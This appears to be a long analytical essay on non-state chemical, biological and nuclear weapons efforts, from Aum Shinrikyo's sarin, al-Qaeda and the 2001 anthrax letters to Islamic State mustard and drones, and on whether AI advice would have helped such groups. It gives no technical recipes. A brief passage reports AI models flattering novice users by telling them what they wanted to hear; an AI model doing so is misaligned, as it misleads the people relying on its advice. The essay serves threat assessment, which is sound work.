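Aum's dealings in Russia are the main reason to doubt that it acted alone. In March 1992 Asahara took 300 followers to Moscow and met the vice president, the speaker of parliament and Oleg Lobov, who later became secretary of Russia's Security Council. Aum registered in Russia as a religious organization that June, bought daily airtime on a state-run radio station, and recruited tens of thousands of followers. Its construction minister, Kiyohide Hayakawa, who led its efforts to get weapons, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

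The staff confirmed that, through these contacts, the sect bought a Soviet-made helicopter and gained a member who worked at the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear laboratory. Much of what else it may have obtained is unproven. A travel company linked to Aum advertised shooting practice at Russian military sites, but the Defense Ministry denied that any training took place at official facilities. Hayakawa's papers contained the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices, but the staff could not tell whether he had ever discussed a purchase with anyone.

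The most serious allegation came from Yoshihiro Inoue, the sect's intelligence chief, who testified in April 1997 that Lobov had provided plans for its sarin plant in return for about $79,000, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Former Russian Security Chief Implicated in 1995 Tokyo Attack*. Lobov had already denied helping the sect, though he admitted meeting its leaders and said they had taken advantage of his "charitable nature". A commentator in The Moscow Times called him the sect's patron and asked whether Russia's intelligence service had been incompetent or had an understanding with Asahara. Inoue was facing murder charges when he testified, so his word alone is not strong evidence.

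Even if Inoue told the truth, this looks more like leakage than sponsorship. The sect paid the Russians, which makes Aum a customer, and an official who sells plans for his own profit is not carrying out his government's policy. The Venezuelan weapons that reached the FARC raised the same problem. Lobov's seniority makes this case harder, because a private deal by such a senior official is difficult to distinguish from a state decision. But there is no good evidence that the Russian government decided to arm Aum, and the State Department's report names only members' contributions and the sect's own businesses as Aum's main funding.

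The allegation still matters because it concerns the one program that worked. If the plans came from Russia, Aum is weaker evidence that a group can make a nerve agent entirely by itself. The sect would still have had to build the plant, run it and keep it hidden. Plans are explicit knowledge, so AI might now provide the same help.

### Failure or warning?

Peter Bergen, of the think tank New America, regards Aum mainly as a failure. He writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, that the sect had trained scientists and access to hundreds of millions of dollars and attacked people in a crowded, enclosed place, but by his count killed only 13. In his view it had a weapon of mass disruption, which could spread panic but not kill on a large scale. He points out that a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Aum's failure suggests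 that money and scientific training are not enough for mass killing, and that a group may also need something only a state can provide.

The CNAS researchers are much less reassured. They concluded that the chemical program was more capable than the subway attack showed, and they warn that a group's failures may be a sign that it will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, as Aum did after three years of useless biological work. The case supports them on the central question, because an independent group made a nerve agent and killed people with it twice. A lethal chemical attack therefore does not require a state sponsor.

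Bergen is right that the death toll was small compared with the sect's resources, but this doesn't show that Aum needed a state sponsor to kill more people. The sect attacked in a hurry, and Transformer suggests that a better-planned attack could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. A sponsor would probably have made Aum more capable, for example by supplying expertise or a finished weapon. But it could also have forbidden the attack, since few governments would want to be caught helping to gas the Tokyo subway.

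Aum is also more relevant to ordinary groups than its wealth suggests. The sect was worth about $1 billion, but Bleek describes spending in the millions on its chemical, biological and nuclear projects. Many armed groups could raise that much, but fewer could recruit an organic chemist and work undisturbed for five years. Those two advantages may have mattered more than Aum's fortune.

Aum is only one case, and a very strange one. The same leaders who made sarin also sent people to Serbia to look for designs for an earthquake machine. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how the sect became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services around the world. But its successes and failures both owed so much to one man's whims that it is a limited basis for judging the wider threat.

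### What advice from an AI would have changed

AI would probably have helped Aum most with the problem of secrecy. Its leaders had to choose between telling more people and doing without their skills. With a capable model, they could have consulted something like an expert in almost any field without telling anyone else. The biological program's leader could have found out sooner how much he didn't know. A company providing the model might have noticed and reported them. An open-weight model would have removed that risk, and a sect that owned computer shops would have had little trouble running one.

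Planning is another weakness that advice could address. Most tests of AI and biological weapons cover laboratory work, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. The article raises the possibility that current models, which are already good at some kinds of logistics, could have helped Aum avoid its mistakes in Tokyo. Such help would make an attack more severe, which Kempkey and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to do. Aum is some evidence against their view, because it had already made the agent and still caused far less harm than it intended.

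A good adviser might also have told the sect to give up its biological projects, which took up much of the period from 1990 to 1993 and were going nowhere. But the sect already had evidence of failure. The animals had survived and the man in the tank had stayed well, yet the leaders went ahead. A model could have explained what those results meant, but it would have relied on descriptions from the same people who were exaggerating their progress to Asahara. Models can also flatter their users. Transformer reports that in exercises Google and Anthropic ran on models available in early 2026, the AI generally sped up experts but confused novices, partly by telling them what they wanted to hear.

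Aum lacked some things that a chatbot can't provide, including biologists with years of practice with living material and a leader who tolerated bad news. A chatbot might have helped the sect get more done before the police arrived, but it could not have kept them away. The sect had five years to work mostly because of Japanese law and because police were reluctant to investigate a religion. Japan has since banned the production and possession of sarin, restricted groups linked to mass killings, and created specialist police units for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. A similar sect there today could get much better advice but would probably have much less time to use it.

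## Al-Qaeda's weapons effort and the anthrax letters of 2001

In late 2001, American forces searching al-Qaeda's abandoned camps in Afghanistan found evidence of a biological weapons program that US intelligence had largely missed. Al-Qaeda had money, leaders who wanted weapons for mass killing, and the protection of the Taliban government, but nobody has shown that a state gave it a CBRN weapon. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US Army anthrax researcher whose job required the kind of expertise that al-Qaeda had spent years looking for.

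### Al-Qaeda looks for scientists

A prosecution witness testified in court that al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994 (McCloud and Osborne, *WMD Terrorism and Bin Laden*, 2008). If he told the truth, the group was interested in nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. In 1998 its leader, Osama bin Laden, said it was his Islamic duty to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

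Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, argues that bin Laden was serious about acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A former CIA officer, Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's effort after September 11 to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had. He writes that al-Qaeda's most senior leaders managed the search for nuclear and biological weapons themselves and hid it from the lower ranks. Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, personally ran the main biological project. Aum's leaders had been similarly secretive, but al-Qaeda tried to bring in outsiders.

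The best known of them was Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear engineer. According to *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002), he had helped set up Pakistan's uranium enrichment project and designed its Khushab reactor, which can make plutonium for weapons. He admired the Taliban and called Pakistan's nuclear capability the property of all Muslims. His views alarmed senior officials, and in March 1999 Pakistan's intelligence service recommended moving him to a desk job. He left the country's atomic energy commission soon after and founded a charity, Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, for the stated purpose of relief work and investment in Afghanistan.

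Mahmood met bin Laden in 2001, though accounts disagree about when. Rediff (2008), citing a book, reports three days of talks in Kandahar in mid-August, which ended inconclusively. Mahmood's son described meetings in 2000 and as late as July 2001, according to the Associated Press' *Bin Laden Sought Help Making Nuclear Bomb* (2003). According to the White House's *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism* (2001), an associate of bin Laden indicated at one meeting that he had nuclear material and asked how to make a weapon with it, and Mahmood replied with information about the infrastructure a nuclear weapons program needs and the effects of nuclear weapons.

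Mahmood's son said that al-Qaeda wanted someone who could train its people and get them enriched material. If so, its leaders knew what they lacked, but Mahmood seems to have given them only general advice, much like what a chatbot could now provide.

Pakistani officials insisted that Mahmood and his colleague Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, an expert on nuclear fuel, didn't know enough to help al-Qaeda build a bomb. One said that such work takes dozens of people and millions of dollars. Pakistan had reasons to play the affair down, and other officials told The New York Times not to take the denials at face value. But this denial is fairly plausible, because Mahmood had spent his career on enrichment and reactors, huge industrial projects that al-Qaeda had little hope of copying in Afghanistan, even with his help.

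Al-Qaeda may have approached many other scientists. Albright and Higgins cite a USA Today report that representatives of al-Qaeda and the Taliban contacted at least ten Pakistani nuclear scientists over two years. Several reportedly agreed to help, but said they would need their government's approval to work in Afghanistan. It is unknown whether they got it. If they did, their help would have been state sponsorship. Mahmood's help looks more like leakage, because he had retired, and the government had pushed him out of his job and detained him for several months after September 11. A state has less control over its former scientists than over its current ones, whom it can refuse permission to work abroad.

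### What the invasion uncovered

President George W. Bush's commission on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, known as the WMD Commission, published its report in March 2005. According to its *Case Study* on al-Qaeda, the group's biological program was extensive and well organized, and had been running for two years before September 11. The program used several sites in Afghanistan, and people with special training ran two of them.

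Before the war, US agencies thought that al-Qaeda had probably obtained a small amount of a dangerous biological agent. They also knew of a facility where it might be able to produce such agents, but had no evidence that it was doing so. An official at the government's Counterterrorist Center told the commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the size of the program. The official added that they might have remained unaware of it if searchers hadn't found a few key papers in Afghanistan.

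The other discoveries were less alarming. The war revealed little new about al-Qaeda's chemical work. In May 2002, experts from the CIA and the Department of Energy saw no credible information that the group had a nuclear weapon or the material for one. A nuclear manual that US forces found discussed openly available ideas. Three experts who reviewed a separate set of documents for CNN still concluded that al-Qaeda had a serious weapons program that focused heavily on a nuclear device. They may well have been right about what al-Qaeda wanted, but documents were easier to get than anything else a nuclear program needs.

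Even al-Qaeda's biological program never produced a weapon that could cause mass casualties. The commission found that US intelligence had judged this correctly before the war, and it warned that some of the reporting on the program might be unreliable. The program was only about two years old, whereas the Soviet scientists at Stepnogorsk needed five years and Aum was still failing after three. Al-Qaeda's lack of a weapon after two years is therefore weak evidence that it could never have made one.

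Al-Qaeda's weapons work seems to have ended because the group lost its sanctuary. The Taliban left Kabul in November 2001, and the staff of Mahmood's charity fled with them. Mowatt-Larssen writes that al-Qaeda did most of its work to get nuclear and biological weapons in the years before September 11. The American response largely destroyed the organization as it had existed, which he considers one likely reason no attack with such weapons followed. In June 2003 the US government warned of a high probability of such an attack within two years, but none occurred.

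The invasion took away al-Qaeda's territory and also killed, captured and scattered its people, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from losing the sites themselves. Still, a group on the run would find it very hard to keep a laboratory going for years, however good the advice it received.

Mowatt-Larssen also suggests that al-Qaeda's leaders were unwilling to settle for a small attack. Some of their followers planned attacks with crude poisons, but Zawahiri canceled one on the New York subway in favor of "something better". Mowatt-Larssen has little doubt that al-Qaeda could have carried out small chemical, biological or radiological attacks if its leaders had been interested. If he is right, their ambition made them more dependent on a state, because the weapons they wanted most were the hardest to make without state help.

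### Mass killing without an advanced weapon

Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, using four hijacked airliners. The hijackers who flew them had trained at ordinary American flight schools. The group needed no state's weapons to cause mass harm on this scale, but it relied on Afghanistan as a safe place to plan and train recruits, and it might have struggled without a state's territory.

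Mowatt-Larssen thinks September 11 counts against the assumption, often made by analysts, that terrorists will choose whichever weapon is easiest to get. Al-Qaeda used airliners because they were the best way to destroy the targets it had picked. He suspects that analysts who made this assumption would have dismissed the plot as too elaborate.

September 11 also shows that an estimate of expected harm can miss a lot if it counts only CBRN weapons. A group that can kill thousands of people in another way may have little use for better advice on biology. Help with planning and coordination could be more useful to it, and the group wouldn't need a laboratory to act on that help.

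### The anthrax letters

Between October 4 and November 20, 2001, 22 people in the United States developed anthrax, and five of them died, including two postal workers. Investigators recovered letters to the television anchor Tom Brokaw, the New York Post, and the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The letters included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great". Mauroni, who was a Pentagon analyst at the time, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (2026) that many people suspected al-Qaeda, which had attacked the country a month earlier.

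The Justice Department describes the investigation that followed as the largest into a biological weapons attack in US history. It involved more than 10,000 interviews on six continents. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that investigators first tried to build a case against Steven Hatfill, a biological warfare expert who had worked for a time in the same Army laboratory as Ivins, but later stopped pursuing him. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him. The government concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010. He had denied any involvement, and his family and some friends continued to insist that he was innocent.

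Some of the evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. Just before the likely mailing dates, he had worked alone late at night and on weekends in the laboratory that stored a flask of anthrax the FBI linked to the letters. Investigators found that he had not shown this pattern before, according to Federal Times' *FBI closes file on anthrax mailings; says Ivins acted alone* (2010). Newsday reported that FBI documents also portrayed a troubled scientist whose career was close to failure when the letters went out, and whose work became more important as the country responded to them.

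If the FBI is right, the attack was a case of leakage from a state program. The US government had built the laboratory, collected the bacteria and paid Ivins to study them for defensive purposes, but its leaders did not intend the attack. His job gave him much of what al-Qaeda was trying to assemble in Afghanistan, including years of practice with the organism and a secure place to work. He also didn't need to hide from the police, because his presence in the laboratory was not obviously suspicious.

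Even with these advantages, the sender killed five people, far fewer than the sarin attacks in Japan did. But the letters went to only a handful of offices, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill thousands. The death toll is therefore a poor guide to the harm that a trained insider could do.

### How far the science supported the FBI

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science behind its investigation. The resulting *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Genetic similarities between the anthrax in the letters and the anthrax in the flask in Ivins's laboratory were consistent with the FBI's account but did not prove it. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently,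 and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility.

The committee also thought the Justice Department had overstated the link. Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The FBI replied that it had relied on a traditional investigation as well as the science.

That reply is reasonable, because the committee looked at only part of the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) explains that the committee did not judge the detective work, review classified material or offer any view on who was guilty. The review made the scientific evidence against Ivins look weaker without clearing him, and because he died before he could be charged, no jury weighed the rest of the evidence.

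The evidence that the anthrax leaked from a research laboratory is stronger than the evidence against Ivins. The committee agreed that the anthrax belonged to a known strain, which Ivins's institute had received in the 1980s and later shared with laboratories around the world. Even if Ivins was innocent, the sender probably got it from a research laboratory, though not necessarily an American one. Near the end of its work, the committee learned that tests at an overseas site, where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program, had given inconsistent evidence of the same strain. It recommended a more thorough review. These results are too inconsistent to justify blaming a foreign group for the letters, but they are a reason not to treat the matter as completely closed.

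The committee could not reach a significant conclusion about how skilled the sender had to be, which limits what we can learn from the case about AI. If Ivins was guilty, an expert with access to a government laboratory could carry out the attack alone, but nobody knows whether someone with far less training could have done the same.

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. The article suggests that a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI is more likely to succeed than a random untrained person with AI. Ivins was closer to the postdoc. Yet American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and Mauroni notes that the country hasn't had another anthrax attack since 2001, so the attempt rate among trained people must be extremely low.

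### Looking for a state behind the threat

Before September 11, senior officials in the Bush administration were so concerned with hostile states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. Intelligence analysts were also divided over al-Qaeda in 2000, according to the WMD Commission. Some specialists in state weapons programs thought terrorism analysts were exaggerating the danger. They argued that non-state actors had limited technology and that Afghanistan lacked the resources and infrastructure for sophisticated weapons.

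The skeptics were right that al-Qaeda could not yet cause mass casualties with such weapons. But they judged it by the standards of a state program, which made a smaller effort in a poor country easy to overlook. The agencies also had very little information. They correctly concluded that bin Laden had no nuclear device, but the commission found that they had no hard data to support this, so they were partly lucky.

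Al-Qaeda probably did not send the anthrax letters, although they seemed to implicate it and made it a natural first suspect. A threat model that starts with hostile governments and the groups they might arm is unlikely to lead investigators to a government's own biodefense staff. States mattered in both cases, but neither al-Qaeda nor the sender of the letters received a finished weapon from a sponsor. The Taliban gave al-Qaeda somewhere to work and, if the FBI is right that Ivins sent the letters, the US Army unintentionally gave him the means to do it.

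The letters and the news of Mahmood's meetings with bin Laden nevertheless increased the White House's fear that a state would arm terrorists. The Bush administration warned that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, might give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda, and it used this warning to help justify the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. That could happen only if Iraq had such weapons, was on good enough terms with al-Qaeda, and was willing to hand the weapons over.

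Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies had concluded that it was still pursuing its weapons programs, according to the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq. The commission later told President Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about those programs, in a letter quoted by the Arms Control Association. Saddam was not al-Qaeda's ally either. The administration had therefore gone to war partly over a weapons transfer that could not have happened, even if Saddam had been willing to make it.

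The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. They also brought some of Saddam's former officials together with al-Qaeda in Iraq, which began setting off crude chlorine bombs in late 2006. The group made the bombs without Saddam's government, which had fallen more than three years earlier.

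## The Islamic State's chemical weapons and drones

Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out about 20 attacks with chlorine bombs between October 2006 and June 2007, according to *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018). The group put the bombs in vehicles and set them off near homes and public places such as markets. One incident exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas. But Strack (2017), in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, concludes that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than their explosives alone. The chlorine did frighten people, and American forces pursued anyone they thought was involved.

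Strack notes that the attacks stopped after the arrest of a leading figure. Binder and colleagues think they may instead have stopped because the group ran short of chlorine, since the Iraqi government seems to have suspended shipments, or because the group lost its freedom to operate when more American troops arrived.

The movement had wanted chemical weapons since at least 1999, when its founder, the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, took an interest in them. But it kept losing its workshops to American-led or Iraqi forces, which found laboratories linked to it in 2003, 2004 and 2013. In June 2014 the group, which now called itself the Islamic State, captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. It soon governed and taxed millions of people in Iraq and Syria and no longer had to hide its laboratories from the local police.

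### A weapons program with a payroll

Much of what is public about the program comes from UNITAD, a United Nations team that gathered evidence of the group's crimes in Iraq. The committee that made the group's weapons had a budget of more than $1 million a month, plus money for raw materials, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Payroll records listed more than 1,000 fighters in production. Those figures cover all of the group's weapons. The chemical program's share of the money is not public, but the program employed hundreds of people. The group also advertised for scientists and attracted recruits from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium.

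In Mosul, the Islamic State took over the university and its laboratories, equipment and chemical stores. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* reports that the group tested toxic substances on prisoners.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2024), which oversees the global ban, found that the program ran much like a government department. The military requested money for chemical supplies, a senior council approved the requests in writing, and the group's treasury paid. The group also moved toxic chemicals freely across the Iraq-Syria border because it controlled both sides.

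Holding territory gave the Islamic State workers such as Suleiman al-Afari, who was a geologist at Iraq's industry ministry when Mosul fell. *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm over Islamic State chemical weapons* (Field, 2019) reports that he kept going to the office after his government salary stopped because such jobs were hard to get. Eventually the militants came and gave him a new assignment. "They had become the government and we now worked for them," he said in an interview quoted in The Daily Beast's *Scientist Claims He Made Chemical Weapons for ISIS*. For 15 months, he managed production of sulfur mustard, a banned chemical weapon that burns the skin and lungs.

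It is unclear how much Afari knew about chemical weapons when he started. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraqi 'Chemical' Scientist Admits to Assisting ISIS* describes him as knowing little, whereas Strack says he was reportedly a weapons expert under Saddam Hussein. Afari was on death row when he gave his interview, so he had good reason to play down his experience.

Other recruits had clearer links to Saddam's chemical program. An engineer known as Abu Malik had worked at its main plant and joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. An air strike killed him in January 2015, six months before the Islamic State first used mustard. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense expert at George Mason University, told The Washington Post that the threat would have been "much higher" if Abu Malik had lived, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Strack is more skeptical about Saddam's veterans. Nobody has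 confirmed that any of those killed or captured had held a senior post, and he takes the low level of expertise in the Islamic State's program as a sign that they hadn't. These views are compatible, because the group seems to have had plenty of workers but very few experts, so losing even one could have mattered a great deal.

### Many attacks and few deaths

The Islamic State fired mustard gas at Kurdish fighters in northeastern Syria in July 2015, 13 months after it took Mosul. Strack identifies the group as the first non-state actor to make a banned chemical agent and deliver it in projectiles.

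The OPCW investigated another attack, on the Syrian town of Marea on September 1, 2015. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Islamic State was responsible and that the mustard was improvised, and considered it extremely unlikely that the agent came from a state's stockpile. A stockpile was a possible source because both Syria and Iraq had once held large stocks of chemical weapons, and the group had overrun military sites where some might have remained. The finding means that the group very probably did not receive the mustard from a state sponsor or obtain a finished weapon that had leaked from a state.

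The Islamic State's deadliest known mustard attack hit Taza Khurmatu, a town in northern Iraq, in March 2016. UN News reported that the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, ordered it himself and wanted as many casualties as possible. Two children died, and thousands of people sought treatment.

Nobody knows how many chemical attacks the group carried out. Strack counted at least 76 in Iraq and Syria from news reports and social media, many of them unverified. Binder and colleagues put the number at perhaps 37, with only a handful of confirmed deaths. UNITAD, which covered only Iraq, found at least 13 and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more. Its mandate ended in September 2024 before it had finished all of its work, as its head had warned (UN News, 2023), and its full report on chemical weapons is confidential.

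On any of these counts, the results were poor for a group of this size. Aum Shinrikyo, which governed no territory, killed 22 people in two chemical attacks. The comparison is a little unfair because Aum attacked unprepared civilians, while the Islamic State mostly fired at battlefields, where deaths are hard to attribute. But Aum also made a more lethal weapon, a nerve agent, and Strack found no public evidence that the Islamic State ever produced one.

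UNITAD's team leader, Paula Silfverstolpe, nevertheless called the program "the most sophisticated" that non-state actors had developed. The description fits its organization and its ability to put chemicals into rockets and shells. But Afari thought the weapons were mainly useful for spreading fear, and told The Washington Post that he didn't believe their quality "was ever at such a dangerous level".

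The leaders may have been disappointed too. Binder and colleagues searched more than 80 issues of the group's magazines and found no mention of chemical weapons in those published soon after 16 chemical incidents, although the group usually boasted about even minor operations. They suggest that the program may have been the pet project of a few people. Yet according to a letter the OPCW examined, the group's senior council offered fighters ten silver coins in July 2016 for using chemical weapons. At least some leaders still wanted more attacks, and no patron could forbid the attacks.

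### Air strikes and the loss of Mosul

American forces captured Afari in February 2016. In about a month of questioning, he named important people and the sites where the group made and stored its weapons. Air strikes followed. The program was already in decline when he was captured. He had recently visited a car repair shop where poorly trained and badly equipped staff were making chemical weapons. By late 2016 the American campaign had destroyed every known facility and killed or captured most of the senior people, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Kurdistan24's *Leaked Docs*.

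The attacks continued after Afari's capture and peaked in April 2016, with eight that month. The last one Strack recorded in Syria was on January 8, 2017, by which time Iraqi forces had cut Mosul off from the rest of the group's territory. Of the 12 recorded in Iraq that year, 11 were in Mosul. After the city fell that summer, he found none up to October, even though the group was fighting for its survival. He infers that the group had not managed to set up production anywhere else.

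The order of events suggests that Mosul mattered more than any one expert or laboratory. The group kept carrying out chemical attacks for more than a year after it lost Afari, but not after it lost Mosul. It probably moved some of its specialists to Syria before the siege, and American officials believed in May 2017 that it was forming a new chemical weapons cell there. But Kurdistan24 reported that classified US documents leaked in 2023 described the group as still trying to obtain expertise. Any files and experts it had saved were evidently not enough to restart the program.

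### Why the drones worked better

Broekaert and Clarke point out in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the Islamic State also built its drone program without a state sponsor. It mostly adapted small commercial drones, which it used to watch enemy positions, guide suicide drivers and drop small bombs.

The Islamic State first killed people with a drone in October 2016, when explosives hidden inside one killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the following spring, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018). Strack recorded about that many chemical attacks in total over three years. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

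The drones were effective against soldiers but did not kill on a mass scale. Military officials believed that the bombs had killed more than a dozen people in total, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was treating at least ten injured people a day. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage argue in *The Islamic State Drone Program* that the group's real innovation was using drones for propaganda. Still, the drones forced troops to take cover. This was also the main effect of the chemical weapons, but Strack notes that the drones achieved it more cheaply and easily.

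The most obvious reason the group did better with drones than with chemical weapons is that it could buy drones that already worked. The manufacturers had done the difficult engineering, so the group's technicians only had to make simple changes. In this respect, a commercial drone is like a finished weapon from a state sponsor. No company sells anything comparable for chemical warfare, so the group had to make its own mustard agent.

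Drones also gave quick feedback. Their cameras could show whether a bomb had hit, and the group could try again the same day. Rassler describes forms from 2015, found in Mosul, on which pilots completed checklists before and after each flight and added comments. Pilots could therefore learn from each other's mistakes. A crew firing a chemical shell at a distant town would have had far more trouble finding out what effect the shell had.

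The Islamic State could also tolerate more failures with drones than with chemical weapons. It was spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, and a lost drone was easy to replace. Chemical weapons needed scarce specialists and equipment, both of which attracted air strikes, so each loss did lasting damage.

The group's enemies also got better at countering its drones. The United States launched a $700 million program to counter small drones, and in the summer of 2017 its aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders. In September there were only seven reported drone sightings. Broekaert and Clarke write that the group's car bombs had also become less effective toward the end of the battle for Mosul, mainly because so many of its engineers were dead. Even fairly simple weapons depended on experienced people and places for them to work.

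Some analysts feared that the Islamic State would use drones to spread chemicals. ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East* found no evidence that the group tried to combine its drone and chemical weapons programs.

### Can territory stand in for a sponsor?

The chemical program is good evidence that territory can replace much of what a sponsor provides. The same movement had wanted chemical weapons for 15 years but had made only crude devices. It produced mustard about a year after taking Mosul and stopped using it when it lost the city. Strack attributes the advance to secure territory, laboratory equipment and easier access to chemicals. Rassler likewise calls control of territory a "critical enabling factor" for the drones.

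But much of what the group gained came from a state. Iraq had built the university and factories, and had trained and employed people like Afari. The Islamic State took all this by force, which resembles leakage on the scale of a whole city. A group that captured desert or forest would gain space and perhaps some taxes, but not a chemistry department. Binder and colleagues also note that other insurgents have held territory without adopting chemical weapons. They think Iraq's long history of making and using these weapons, and the Syrian government's use of them nearby, help explain why the Islamic State adopted them.

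Holding territory also protected the group less well than a state sponsor could have. The group had to hide laboratories in residential neighborhoods because the United States could bomb any site it identified. A sponsor can host a laboratory on its own soil, where an attack would risk war with a government. The Islamic State never had this protection, though it has limits: the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 when the Taliban were sheltering al-Qaeda. Governing a city also made the group easier to find, because it kept payrolls and receipts, employed hundreds of people who could inform on it, and had a capital that its enemies could surround.

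### What an adviser could do for a group without land

A plot in Sydney suggests the limits of remote advice. In 2017 an Islamic State controller in Syria instructed two brothers in Australia on how to build a device to release a toxic gas. The controller could answer their questions, much as a chatbot can, and they had obtained some of the chemicals. Police said the brothers were still "a mile and a half away" from a working device when officers arrested them. Binder and colleagues knew of no other case in which the group had passed its chemical weapons skills abroad. The brothers might have got further with more time, but they had no territory where they could keep working out of reach of the police.

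Islamic State supporters have published detailed drone manuals since April 2024. In *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, Dass (2026) finds that most drone plots by people acting alone have still failed. In several of his examples, police intervened before an attack. Some of the suspects were already technically skilled, including an engineering PhD student in Britain, and better instructions would not have prevented their arrest.

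An AI adviser could have taught Afari much of the theory he needed, and it might have partly made up for the loss of Abu Malik. It could also do some of the work of the group's offices, such as translating for foreign recruits or looking for patterns in hundreds of flight reports. It could not tax a city, seize a factory or give a group years to practice. These limits matter less for drones, because a small group can buy the main component and learn from failures at little expense. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make the more likely kinds of terrorism only moderately worse, though they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up. The Islamic State evidently sees some value in AI, since its members have trained Nigerian militants to use it.

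AI could help most with secrecy, which holding territory made harder. The Islamic State needed a large staff, and one prisoner exposed much of its chemical program. As in Aum's case, private advice from an open-weight model would let a group involve fewer people. Such a group would be harder to find than the Islamic State was, but it would have far less money and nowhere safe for large-scale production.

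## What Libya and Iran gave armed groups, and what sponsors hold back

The Islamic State had to capture a city to get the laboratories, factories and trained workers of a state. Other groups have received weapons and training from governments that wanted to help them. Libya armed the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which used violence to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Iran has armed Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. Both governments supplied large quantities of conventional weapons, but there is no public evidence that either gave a group a CBRN weapon. Most of their likely reasons for holding back would not limit the help a group could get from AI.

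### Libya and the IRA

In 1992 Libya was under sanctions over the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and wanted better relations with Britain. At secret meetings in Geneva and Cairo, its officials told the British what they had given the IRA. *Extent of Libyan backing for IRA 'shocked' British* (McCullagh, McMorrow and McCarthy) describes five shipments, one in 1973 and four in 1985 and 1986. They included 1,450 Kalashnikov rifles, 66 machine guns, ten surface-to-air missiles and almost six tonnes of Semtex, a military explosive. Libya had also trained IRA members and paid the group more than $12.6 million in cash. The British had expected roughly these weapons, but the amount of money shocked them.

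Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, seems to have cared more about hurting Britain than about the IRA's cause, according to The Independent. His contact with the IRA lapsed in 1976 and resumed only after his relations with Britain broke down in 1984. American aircraft based in Britain bombed Tripoli in 1986, giving him another motive for revenge.

The Independent judged that Libya's weapons turned the IRA from an ordinary terrorist organization into "a small army". A British dossier now in Irish government files (Department of Foreign Affairs, *Libyan Arms Supplies to the Provisional IRA (PIRA)*, 1990) counts more than 170 Semtex attacks in Northern Ireland and describes attacks on British servicemen in the Netherlands and West Germany. In June 1988, heavy machine guns forced down a helicopter near the Irish border. Britain used the dossier in its case against Libya, so it probably shows the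 weapons at their most damaging. The IRA had been killing people long before most of the weapons arrived, but Libya's help let it fight harder, for longer and in more places.

But the IRA did not come close to using everything it had. The dossier estimates that attacks and police seizures had accounted for about a tonne of Semtex, roughly a sixth of what Libya later admitted sending. By then, a shortage of explosives was clearly not limiting how many people the IRA killed.

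In October 1987 French authorities stopped the Eksund, a ship carrying about 120 tonnes of weapons to the group, more than the previous four shipments combined. An Irish minister later told a Libyan official that if the cargo had arrived "there would have been civil war in Ireland", according to The Irish Times' *IRA arms shipment from Libya would have caused civil war in Ireland* (2022). The minister was complaining about Libya's conduct and may have been exaggerating.

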